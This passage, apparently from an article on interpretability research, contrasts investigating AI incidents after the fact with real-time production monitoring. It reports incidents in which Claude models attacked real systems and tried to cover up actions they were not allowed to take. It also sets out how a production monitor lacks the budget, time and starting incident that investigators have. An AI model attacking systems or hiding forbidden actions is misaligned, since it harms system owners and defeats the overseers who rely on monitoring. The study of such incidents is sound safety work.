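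The same tools are easier to use after something has gone wrong. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into investigating incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In such an investigation, the behaviour is already established, and explaining it often depends on knowing what the model was representing when it acted. Researchers can afford $200 to read one transcript closely, and they have time to test each explanation against the logs, the training data and further experiments. A production monitor has to assess each new transcript without a known incident to start from, a comparable budget or time for those tests.
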